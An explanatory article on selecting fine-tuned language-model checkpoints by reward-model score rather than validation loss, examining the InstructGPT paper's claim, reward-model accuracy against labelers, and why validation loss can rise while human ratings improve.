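# Selecting language-model checkpoints by reward-model score instead of validation loss

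## Checkpoints, validation loss and reward models

Fine-tuning a language model leaves several saved versions, called checkpoints, and checkpoint selection is the choice of which one to use after training. People commonly keep the last checkpoint or the one that best predicts held-out example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead chose checkpoints of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, by their reward-model scores. The reward model, a second model trained on human judgments, scored each checkpoint's own answers.

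### A run and the choice it leaves

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples, each pairing a prompt with an answer worth imitating. The training procedure goes through each answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the model's weights to give the next token a higher probability. One full pass through the examples is an epoch. A run often lasts several epochs, and the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

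*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a paper on building fine-tuning data, documents one such run in enough detail to show the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. They also recorded the validation loss, which measures prediction error on held-out answers (lower is better). The loss fell from 1.21 after the first epoch to 1.18 after the second, then rose to 1.43 after the sixth, 2.11 after the tenth and 2.24 after the last.

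Of the 15 checkpoints, the researchers kept the one from epoch 11 because its answers to held-out prompts had the highest win rate after a correction for answer length. Its validation loss was 2.19, nearly twice the minimum, which was reached at epoch 2. Without any selection, they would have kept the final checkpoint, from epoch 15.

The choice of checkpoint can matter a fair amount. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 runs, most of them on mathematics problems, with 10 to 31 checkpoints in each. In the median run, the best checkpoint answered 3.5 percentage points more of the test questions correctly than the worst. Some of that gap is due to chance because the number of test questions is limited, so the gap overstates what a selection rule (the measure used to pick which checkpoint to keep) could gain on new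 questions.

### Validation loss

Before training starts, the person running it sets some of the example answers aside. These are the reference answers, and validation loss measures how well a checkpoint predicts them. For a checkpoint $c$ and a held-out set of prompts $x_i$ with reference answers $y_i$, it is

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j \log p_c(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the $i$-th reference answer, $y_{i,<j}$ is the tokens before it, $p_c$ is the probability that the checkpoint assigns, and $N$ is the total number of reference tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a 400-token answer counts forty times as much as a 10-token one.

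A very short case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their mean, the loss, is 0.77. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15. The exponential of a larger number is always larger, so perplexity and loss put checkpoints in the same order, and whatever holds for selection by one holds for selection by the other. In the Mistral run, a loss of 1.18 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.31 for each reference token, and a loss of 2.24 to about 0.11. (The typical probability is a geometric mean.)

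Computing validation loss requires reference answers and a single pass of the checkpoint over each of them. At every position, the checkpoint receives the true earlier tokens of the reference answer, and the calculation uses the probability it assigns to the next true token, regardless of what it would have written itself. Because the checkpoint generates no text, the calculation takes little compute and gives the same number when repeated. For the same reason, validation loss does not evaluate the answers that the model writes for users.

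An absolute loss value means little outside the setting in which it was measured. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) performed about a thousand short fine-tuning runs on four customer datasets and found that the choice of dataset explained between 56% and 87% of the variance in final loss, far more than learning rate or batch size. A loss of 1.2 on one dataset may therefore be worse than a loss of 1.6 on another. Checkpoints from a single run can be compared by loss if they are all measured on the same held-out answers.

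Selection by validation loss is still routine. Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, a documentation page for a widely used training tool, uses perplexity as the metric in its example of keeping only the best checkpoint. The tool's reference page, *Trainer*, gives evaluation loss as the default objective in searches over training settings when the user supplies no other metric. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) computed validation loss every 100 training steps and kept the checkpoint where it was lowest. In one run, the loss rose from 1.46 to 6.99 between two consecutive measurements before it recovered. A problem that obvious can be detected without a reward model. It is harder to choose between checkpoints that all write fluent, sensible answers but differ in how good those answers are.

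### Reward models

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. The standard recipe comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a model already fine-tuned to write summaries and added one small layer that turns its internal state into a number. Then they trained it on human comparisons, in which a person looked at two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. People didn't have to assign scores to the summaries, because training adjusts the model so that its scores agree with as many of the choices as possible.

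Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the one that the person rejected. For each comparison the training procedure minimises the pairwise loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 0.5 higher, the loss falls to 0.47, and if it scores 0.5 lower, the loss rises to 0.97. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones, most strongly for pairs currently scored in the wrong order.

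The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, $d$. The predicted probability of preference is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, so the odds of preference are $p/(1-p) = e^{d}$, and $d$ is the logarithm of those odds. If the difference is 0.5, the odds are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, and the reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time (1.65 divided by 2.65). A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

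Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation project with open models and reported the scores for several summaries of one Reddit post. The post author's own summary scored −1.66, and the summary from a fine-tuned model scored −3.42. The difference of 1.76 corresponds to odds of about 5.8 to 1, or a predicted 85% preference for the human summary. When Huang and colleagues compared predicted preferences with actual human choices, accuracy was higher for larger score differences but only loosely matched the predicted probabilities, so a percentage calculated from a score difference is best treated as a rough guide to how strong the preference is.

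The negative scores in this example do not mean that the summaries are bad. Adding 10 to every score would not change the differences between scores, and so would not change the pairwise loss. Training therefore does not determine the zero point, and researchers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A score is informative only when compared with the scores that the same reward model gives to other answers.

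A checkpoint's reward score is the mean of the reward model's outputs over the checkpoint's answers to a set of held-out prompts. Unlike validation loss, this score requires no reference answers, but it does require newly generated text from every checkpoint. It also requires a reward model, which must first be trained on thousands of human choices.

### Human win rate

Validation loss and reward score are both substitutes for the human win rate, which is more expensive to measure. The win rate is the share of prompts on which people prefer a model's answer to an opponent's. Stiennon and colleagues used the reference summaries as the opponent. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference 61% of the time, against 43% for an ordinary fine-tuned model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues used one of their own fine-tuned models as the opponent,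 since its quality lay near the middle of the range. A win rate of 60% against a weak opponent may be less impressive than 45% against a strong one, so win rates for different checkpoints are comparable only if the opponent and the prompts stay fixed.

Having people rate every checkpoint is impractical, mostly because it takes too many judgments. Even trained labelers disagree about answers. Those who produced the InstructGPT data, drawn from a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence and many must be averaged. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within three percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 independent judgments, or about 16,000 for the 15 checkpoints of the Mistral run. Four such runs would require about as many judgments as the whole summarisation dataset contains, and a team that tries several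 learning rates has more than four runs. The margin of error for the difference between two win rates is about 1.4 times as large, which makes it hard to rank neighbouring checkpoints that differ by a point or two.

Once people have made the comparisons used to train a reward model, it can score any number of answers from any number of checkpoints without further human comparisons. However, its scores may not remain a good guide to what people would have chosen.

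### The claim and its three questions

The claim under examination, which comes from the InstructGPT paper, is that a checkpoint's reward score predicts human preference better than its validation loss does. A person who adopts the reward score as a selection rule on the strength of it is relying on answers to three questions:

- Does validation loss misrank checkpoints, so that people prefer the answers of one with a higher loss?
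- Does the reward score rank checkpoints as people would?
- Does choosing by reward score give a better model than keeping the final checkpoint?

These questions need separate answers. Validation loss might misrank checkpoints badly, and the reward score might also misrank them in a different way. It is also not settled that loss always misleads. O'Neill and colleagues used validation loss for every selection in their study, then checked it against task scores from an automated judge. With the base model, dataset and fine-tuning method held fixed, lower loss generally went with higher judged quality. However, they compared runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, so the result applies only indirectly to checkpoints from a single run. It also relies on the judgments of another language model.

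The comparison with the final checkpoint is the easiest to forget. If the final checkpoint and the checkpoint with the highest reward score each win 55% of the time against some fixed opponent, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wins 50%, then selecting by reward score beats selecting by validation loss by five points but does no better than keeping the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues measure the two gains separately for this reason. In their mathematics runs, two rules based on the checkpoints' generated answers, neither of which used a reward model, beat selection by validation loss, but they could not establish any gain over the final checkpoint from the data.

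## The InstructGPT claim and the numbers behind it

Ouyang and colleagues claim in half a sentence of an appendix that the reward score is "more predictive of human preference results compared to validation loss", but they give no figure for this. They do describe the training runs and the reward model's accuracy, and OpenAI's earlier summarisation project published agreement rates for two measures related to validation loss. Those numbers give a rough idea of how well supported the claim is.

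### The supervised runs

The training data consisted of 12,725 prompts with answers written by OpenAI's contractors. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 1,430. The researchers made several prompts from a single contractor instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it, so the data contains fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions.

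Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on this data for 16 epochs at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). One epoch took about 400 weight updates at the two smaller sizes and about 1,600 at the largest. After the first epoch, the models overfitted and their validation loss rose. Someone selecting by validation loss would therefore have kept a model from around the end of epoch 1. But the researchers report that training for more epochs improved both the reward score and the human preference ratings. They don't say how large the improvement was or at which model sizes they checked it.

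It is also unclear what the reward score selected. The researchers tried seven learning rates at the smaller sizes and five at the largest. They also tuned the number of epochs, and used a geometric search for both settings (every candidate value is a fixed multiple of the one before). The "final models" could therefore differ in learning rate, run length, or the point in the run at which they were saved. Since the paper gives 16 epochs as the training length for all the supervised models, the chosen ones may well be the final checkpoints of their runs, in which case the reward score determined only the learning rate and run length. The researchers don't report the epoch of the model they kept.

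This matters because of the way the learning rate fell during training. It followed half a cosine wave down to 10% of its starting value, so that after a fraction $t$ of the run it stood at

$$0.1 + 0.45\,(1 + \cos \pi t)$$

times the starting value. Two epochs into a 16-epoch run, $t$ is 1/8 and the learning rate is still at 97% of its start. A run planned to last two epochs has by then come down to 10%. Both models have seen every example twice, but the first is still making large updates and the second has settled. If the statement that more epochs help comes from runs of different planned lengths, it doesn't follow that later checkpoints within one run beat earlier ones.

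The models selected this way served as the paper's supervised baselines; the models from which reinforcement learning started came from separate, shorter runs.

Ouyang and colleagues cite a paper from their own group, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), as a precedent for the early overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Ouyang and colleagues cite this work only for the rise in validation loss, and present the continued improvement in human ratings as their own finding. Wu and colleagues took most of their training settings from the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, which trained supervised models for one epoch. InstructGPT's validation loss began to rise at about that point, so a one-epoch run can't show how people would rate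 answers from later checkpoints.

Both projects still used loss to guide some decisions. Wu and colleagues concluded from log loss that it helped to show the model summaries of the earlier parts of a book, though they chose the sampling parameters mostly by human evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues discovered that they had trained some of their supervised models at a lower numerical precision than the rest. Using the supervised loss, they estimated that this did less harm than the effect of a 20% change in model size. Neither decision involved choosing between early and late checkpoints, where InstructGPT's loss and human ratings differed.

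### What a test of the claim would need

To show that reward score predicts human preference better than validation loss, a researcher needs both measures and the human win rate for every model compared. The researcher can then calculate how closely each measure's ranking of the models matches the ranking by win rate, and put an error bar on the difference between the two results. Ouyang and colleagues publish no human ratings for individual checkpoints, no correlation and no error bars. They plot reward score against training progress for two baselines trained on other data, but not for the supervised models that the claim concerns.

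Taken at face value, the InstructGPT report answers one of the three questions from the previous section. People preferred answers from models with a higher validation loss, so validation loss misranked those models. There is no particular reason to doubt this, and the Mistral run described earlier shows a similar pattern with an automated judge instead of people.

The report is much weaker evidence for the reward score. The reward score and the human ratings both rose with more epochs, so over that range, always keeping the longest-trained model would have agreed with people just as well, without any scoring. Telling the two rules apart would require a stretch of training in which human ratings and the reward score fell together, or two runs of equal length at different learning rates where people preferred the one with the higher reward score. The researchers tried up to seven learning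 rates per model size and may have seen such cases, but they describe none, so the paper contains no evidence on whether selecting by reward score beats keeping the final checkpoint.

A further gap concerns the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues write that they used the reward score "on the validation set", but they had three validation sets, and these differ a good deal:

| Validation set | Prompts | Share from customers | Mean prompt length |
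|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning | 1,653 | 6% | 401 tokens |
| Comparisons, for the reward model | 17,887 | 80% | 209 tokens |
| Prompts only, for reinforcement learning | 16,185 | 100% | 186 tokens |

The demonstrations are the natural set for computing validation loss, but the researchers could have computed the reward score on prompts from any of the three sets. The human ratings that both measures were meant to predict came mainly from customer prompts. If the researchers used one of the two larger sets for the reward score, the comparison varied the prompts as well as the measure, and the reward score had the more relevant prompts.

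Only 103 of the 1,653 demonstration prompts held out for validation came from customers, and the rest came from contractors. Reference answers average 38 tokens for contractor prompts and 88 for customer prompts, so contractor prompts account for about 87% of the tokens in the validation loss. A validation loss calculated on several thousand customer prompts might have predicted the ratings noticeably better. But if the researchers calculated both measures on the same 1,653 prompts, the comparison was fair and the claim is stronger than it looks.

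Even on the larger sets, the error bars would be wider than if every prompt were independent, because prompts from one customer tend to resemble one another. The 14,399 customer prompts in the reward model's validation set came from only about 500 customers, an average of 28 each.

### Other choices made by reward score

Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward score to prepare models for comparison with InstructGPT. Two of these were 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, which are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. For these two, the paper explicitly states that the researchers used the score to choose checkpoints.

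For FLAN, the InstructGPT researchers tried two learning rates and had the reward model score each checkpoint's answers to the validation prompts. The score levelled off after about 400,000 training examples, so they concluded that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score, from 896,000 examples into the run with the lower learning rate. For T0, they made two runs with different batch sizes and learning rates, one of 1.28 million examples and one of 1 million. They again chose by reward-model score and kept the checkpoint from 896,000 examples into the longer run.

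When a curve is flat, where it peaks depends largely on chance. The FLAN checkpoint at 896,000 examples was probably not much better by reward score than one at 500,000. The flatness was more useful to the researchers than the peak, because it gave them a reason to stop training. They report no human ratings for the checkpoints they didn't choose, so these runs can't show whether reward score was a good way to choose.

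OpenAI had a good practical reason to use the reward score here, because the reward model could score answers to its customers' own prompts. Classification and question answering dominate collections such as FLAN and T0, but they made up only about 18% of what those customers asked for, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Validation loss on held-out FLAN examples would have measured progress on tasks that customers rarely set.

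One of the paper's results depends on this selection. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the chosen FLAN model 78% of the time and to the chosen T0 model 79% of the time, each with an uncertainty of 4 points. If the reward score missed a better checkpoint, these percentages are too high, though a baseline a few points stronger would still have lost.

The other baseline was GPT-3 without fine-tuning but with a prefix, a piece of text placed before the user's instruction to get the model to follow it. Two of the paper's authors held a competition in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 to find his two best prefixes, and the prefix with the highest reward score on the validation prompts won. The prefix seems to have worked, since labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time but to GPT-3 with the prefix only 71%. But nobody reports human ratings for the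 losing prefixes, and any sensible prefix might have produced much of the improvement.

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers chose checkpoints by human ratings rather than by reward score. They had people rate answers from runs with different learning rates on a scale from 1 to 7, and kept the checkpoints with the highest ratings. Reinforcement learning directly raises the reward score, so a high score after training is weaker evidence of quality than the same score from a model that wasn't trained to raise it.

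### How accurately the reward model predicts labelers

A reward model's scores can only rank checkpoints as people would if the model can tell better answers from worse ones. Ouyang and colleagues publish figures on this.

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters, regardless of the size of the model whose answers it scored. Its training data covered 33,207 prompts, and for each one a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers trained the reward model for one epoch because further epochs quickly overfitted it and visibly worsened its validation loss. They therefore relied on validation loss for the reward model, although they set it aside when selecting supervised models. These decisions are compatible because a reward model's validation loss measures how well the model predicts human choices, which is its only purpose.

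To measure how much the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular labelers, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on the comparisons from four groups and tested on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with three random seeds. The reward models picked the labeler's preferred answer 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time for those in the group left out. Guessing would give 50%. An appendix reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.

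The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (the 73% given earlier). A separate set of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. These outsiders are also called "held-out" labelers, but they are not the people behind the 69.6% figure, who were members of the main team whose comparisons the researchers withheld from one reward model. Going by the main team's figures, the reward model predicts the choice of a labeler whose comparisons it was trained on about as well as a second labeler would, and does about three percentage points worse for other labelers.

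Disagreement among labelers also limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair. A perfect predictor always names that answer, and so matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability $m$. Two randomly chosen labelers agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If every pair were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement would imply an $m$ of about 0.84, and a perfect predictor would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 72.6% agreement would mean that 45% of pairs were unanimous, and a perfect predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. All other mixtures lie between these extremes. So the reward model's 72.4% accuracy is about 0.2 to 11 points below a perfect predictor's, assuming that the pairs used to measure accuracy were about as contentious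 as those used to measure agreement.

Some features of the set-up favour the reward score for choosing supervised models. Most of the comparison data consisted of answers from supervised models, so the reward model was scoring the kind of text it had trained on. Largely the same contractors supplied the comparisons and the final ratings. But the researchers told labelers to prioritise helpfulness while the training data was being collected, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A checkpoint that gave confident, helpful and slightly false answers could therefore have received a high reward score and a lower final rating.

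An accuracy of 72% on pairs of answers also doesn't carry over directly to pairs of checkpoints. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels random errors, but not an error that favours one checkpoint on most prompts. To conclude that the reward score predicts human preferences better than validation loss does, one needs the corresponding figure for validation loss, which InstructGPT's researchers don't give.

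### The closest published comparison

Stiennon and colleagues come closest to supplying it. They took pairs of summaries that labelers had compared and calculated how often various automatic measures picked the summary the labelers preferred. They tested their reward model, ROUGE (a standard score for the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference), and the log-probability of the summary under a supervised model (how likely that model would have been to write it). They also tested the summary's length and the amount of text it copied from the post.

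They report results separately for summaries written by supervised models and by human-feedback models, meaning models that had gone through reinforcement learning against the reward model. The main figures are these, along with a test on news articles, a kind of text on which the reward model had never trained:

| Measure | Summaries compared | Agreement with labelers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Reddit posts, supervised models | about 57% |
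| ROUGE | Reddit posts, human-feedback models | about 50% |
| Log-probability | human-feedback models | 50% or less |
| Reward model | human-feedback models | 62% |
| Reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | news articles | 62.4% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | news articles | 66.5% |
| Another labeler | news articles | 66.9% |

On summaries from human-feedback models, log-probability predicted people's preferences no better than chance, and computing it with a larger supervised model did not reliably help. The reward model was right 62% of the time, on comparisons that were also hard for people. The project's researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single human-feedback model that sampled its words with a lot of randomness. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run probably produce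 pairs closer to the hard ones, since their answers differ less in quality than answers from unrelated models.

The log-probability row uses $\log p_s(y \mid x)$ to compare answers $y$ under one fixed supervised model $s$, while validation loss compares models on fixed reference answers. The row is therefore not a result about validation loss, even though both are computed from the probabilities that a supervised model assigns to text.

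A measure can fail at ranking answers and still succeed at ranking checkpoints. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each a single token long, and the good one is the reference answer. An early checkpoint gives the good answer a probability of 0.2 and the bad one 0.8. A later checkpoint gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both checkpoints give the bad answer the higher log-probability, so ranking the answers by log-probability is wrong in both cases. The validation loss, calculated on the good answer, is 1.61 for the early checkpoint and 0.92 for the later one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lower loss is therefore correct, because the later checkpoint writes the good answer twice as often.

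The low figure for log-probability may also owe something to the way in which the human-feedback models came about. During reinforcement learning Stiennon and colleagues rewarded a summary $y$ of a post $x$ with

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_h(y \mid x)}{p_s(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $p_h$ the model in training and $p_s$ the supervised model from which it started. The second term penalises the new model for drifting away from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training ran all the way to the best possible model under this objective, that model would satisfy

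$$\log p_h(y \mid x) = \log p_s(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the post. Now take two summaries of the same post, A and B, that the human-feedback model is equally likely to write. The left-hand side is the same for both, so

$$\log p_s(A \mid x) - \log p_s(B \mid x) = -\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

The summary with the higher reward score must have the lower log-probability under the supervised model. In the project's main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, so a reward advantage of 0.5 would correspond to a log-probability lower by 10. A summary that the supervised model would almost never produce appears among the new model's samples only if its reward score is high enough to compensate.

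Real training stops well short of this optimum, and two samples are rarely equally likely, so the actual effect is weaker than the formula implies. It still lowers log-probability's agreement with human preferences, provided that the reward score tracks those preferences at all. The effect doesn't occur among the checkpoints of a supervised run, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't involve the reward model. The researchers write that log-probability's agreement with labelers "drops" to 50% or below on human-feedback samples, which implies that it was higher on supervised samples, the ones that matter for choosing an SFT checkpoint.

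ROUGE, the other metric in the table related to validation loss, uses no model probabilities but also depends on a reference answer. It gives a summary a higher score for resembling that answer, whether or not the resemblance makes the summary better. Its 57% on supervised samples is some evidence that closeness to a reference predicts preference poorly, even for ordinary fine-tuned models. But this figure again comes from comparing pairs of summaries, and a metric with only a small advantage over chance on each pair can still rank models reliably when averaged over enough posts.

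The summarisation results therefore support part of the reasoning behind the InstructGPT claim. The reward model picked the summaries people preferred more often than chance where likelihood and overlap with a reference were no longer informative, even though it had flaws, including a bias towards long summaries. However, the results include no ranking of checkpoints. The project's supervised models saw each training example once, so its researchers hardly faced the choice that InstructGPT's researchers did, which was whether to keep a model from long after its validation loss had started to rise.

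## Why validation loss can rise while answers improve

InstructGPT's validation loss started to rise after one epoch, but its human ratings kept improving. Four mechanisms can cause this, and all of them may occur in a single run. Each arises because validation loss measures how well a checkpoint predicts the reference answers, not how good its own answers are.

### Confident mistakes

The logarithmic penalty for a reference token has no upper limit. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and 6.9 at 0.001. A few tokens with tiny probabilities can therefore outweigh many well-predicted ones.

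Suppose we evaluate two checkpoints from one run on a ten-token reference answer. The early checkpoint gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at eight positions. At the other two, it gives the correct token 0.3 and another token a higher probability. The late checkpoint gives the correct token 0.95 at nine positions and 0.001 at the remaining one.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
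| Positions where the correct token is the top choice | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total penalty at those positions | 4.09 | 0.46 |
| Total penalty at the others | 2.41 | 6.91 |
| Validation loss (mean over ten tokens) | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The late checkpoint gets more tokens right but has the higher loss, and 94% of that loss comes from one token. If it had assigned that token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, its loss would have been 0.51, well below the early checkpoint's. A user would be unlikely to notice this change, because the correct token would almost never appear at that position with either probability.

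Training pushes models towards overconfidence. Once a model ranks the right token first nearly everywhere in its training examples, it can lower the training loss further only by moving those probabilities closer to 1. The extra confidence carries over to new text, where some of the top choices are wrong. The model is then miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. With unlimited data, minimising this loss would produce perfect calibration, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, but calibration is no longer guaranteed when a model overfits a finite dataset. Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in image and text classifiers with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and that calibration could worsen while the error rate fell.

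Fine-tuned language models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 short texts for 260 epochs. Its validation perplexity rose roughly tenfold, but the share of validation tokens at which its top choice was wrong hardly changed. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained for too long does badly on much the same tokens as a normally trained one, but does far worse on them.

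### One reference among many good answers

A held-out prompt usually comes with one reference answer, though many other answers might be as good. Suppose an answer can open with either of two equally good tokens, A and B, and half of the references use each. An early checkpoint gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and a bad opening 0.10. A later one gives A 0.90, B 0.09 and the bad opening 0.01. The chance of a bad opening has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the average loss on the opening token has risen from 0.80 to 1.26. The whole increase comes from references that open with B, which the later checkpoint rarely uses.

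Supervised fine-tuning tends to create such lopsided preferences. Write $z_j$ for the model's raw score (logit) for token $j$ at some position, $p_j$ for the resulting probability and $y$ for the reference token. The gradient of the loss at that position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j = y]$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Each update therefore raises the reference token's score and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability, whether the other token was a blunder or a synonym. Ruan and colleagues argue that many epochs of this make the alternatives' probabilities decay exponentially. Their main examples are mathematics problems, which have one correct result but many valid ways to reach it. A model can keep arriving at the result by a route of its own while giving the reference's route a very low probability.

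### Mistakes that build on one another

When a checkpoint writes an answer, it predicts each token from the tokens it has already written, including any mistakes, so one mistake can lead to others. This doesn't happen when validation loss is calculated, because the checkpoint then predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a reference text.

Small changes in the per-token error rate can greatly affect whole answers. Suppose an early checkpoint has a 1% chance at each token of making an error the answer never recovers from, and a later one has a 0.2% chance. A 200-token answer avoids such errors 13% of the time with the early checkpoint and 67% of the time with the later one. If the probability removed from these errors is spread proportionally over the other tokens, the loss falls by only about 0.008, which a slight increase in overconfidence would more than cancel.

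Repetition is the most familiar error of this kind. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which TinyLlama, asked to continue a story about a man remembering a family holiday, repeated one sentence about fatherhood until it reached the length limit. Human-written reference texts rarely contain such loops, so validation loss barely measures how easily a model starts or stops repeating itself.

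Experiments on training data support the idea that these contexts matter. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies training agents (language models that work through a task in many steps) on demonstrations by a stronger model. Adding more demonstrations doesn't directly teach an agent to recover from its own errors, because the stronger model doesn't make them. The researchers therefore had the stronger model take over for a few steps partway through the agent's own attempts. On command-line coding tasks, training on these short continuations beat the best result from full demonstrations alone and cut the estimated cost of running the stronger model by 83%. On a question-answering benchmark, the saving was 20%.

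### Probabilities that decoding hides

Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws tokens at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured this on competition mathematics and found that higher temperatures made improbable tokens more frequent, which raised the model's average uncertainty.

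Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty poor tokens have 0.01 each. Sampling picks one of the poor tokens 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.6% of the time at 0.5. Greedy decoding never picks one. Validation loss uses the probabilities at a temperature of 1, regardless of how the model will be decoded. In the ten-token example, the checkpoints' confidence doesn't matter under greedy decoding, and the late checkpoint is better because it gets nine tokens right while the early one gets eight.

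If researchers sample from every checkpoint at a temperature of 1, later checkpoints may write better text merely because their distributions are sharper. An early checkpoint might do as well at a lower temperature.

### Good samples with poor likelihood

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis et al., 2015) shows that an image model can produce good samples and still have poor likelihood. For example, a lookup table that stores enough training images and returns one at random produces convincing pictures but gives unseen images a very low likelihood.

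Validation loss can also stay low when most answers are worthless. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a model that produces noise 99% of the time and excellent samples the other 1%. This model gives any reference answer at least a hundredth of the probability that a model producing only the excellent samples would, so its total negative log-likelihood is at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, higher. Over a 400-token answer, that adds at most about 0.012 per token to the loss.

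Like the lookup table, fine-tuned models whose answers improve as their validation loss rises might just be reproducing their training data.

### Hyperfitting

Carlsson and colleagues tested an extreme case, which they call hyperfitting. They fine-tuned pretrained models for 20 epochs on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. Then they had the models continue 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC news, using greedy decoding and starting from the first 32 tokens of each text. Freelance annotators compared each continuation with the original human one, without being told which was which, and could call the two equally good. Three annotators judged each pair.

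The table gives perplexity on the 32-token openings and how often annotators rated the model's continuation at least as good as the human one when the whole text was 256 tokens long.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | At least as good, before | At least as good, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
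| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

Perplexity got much worse for every model, while human ratings got much better. This is a very clear case of loss misranking models.

Recitation of the training data doesn't explain the improvement. Fewer than 2% of the continuations shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, although the longest overlap was 40 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with a filter that stopped the model from extending any five-token match with the training data. With the filter, the ratings for the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%, and TinyLlama's rose slightly.

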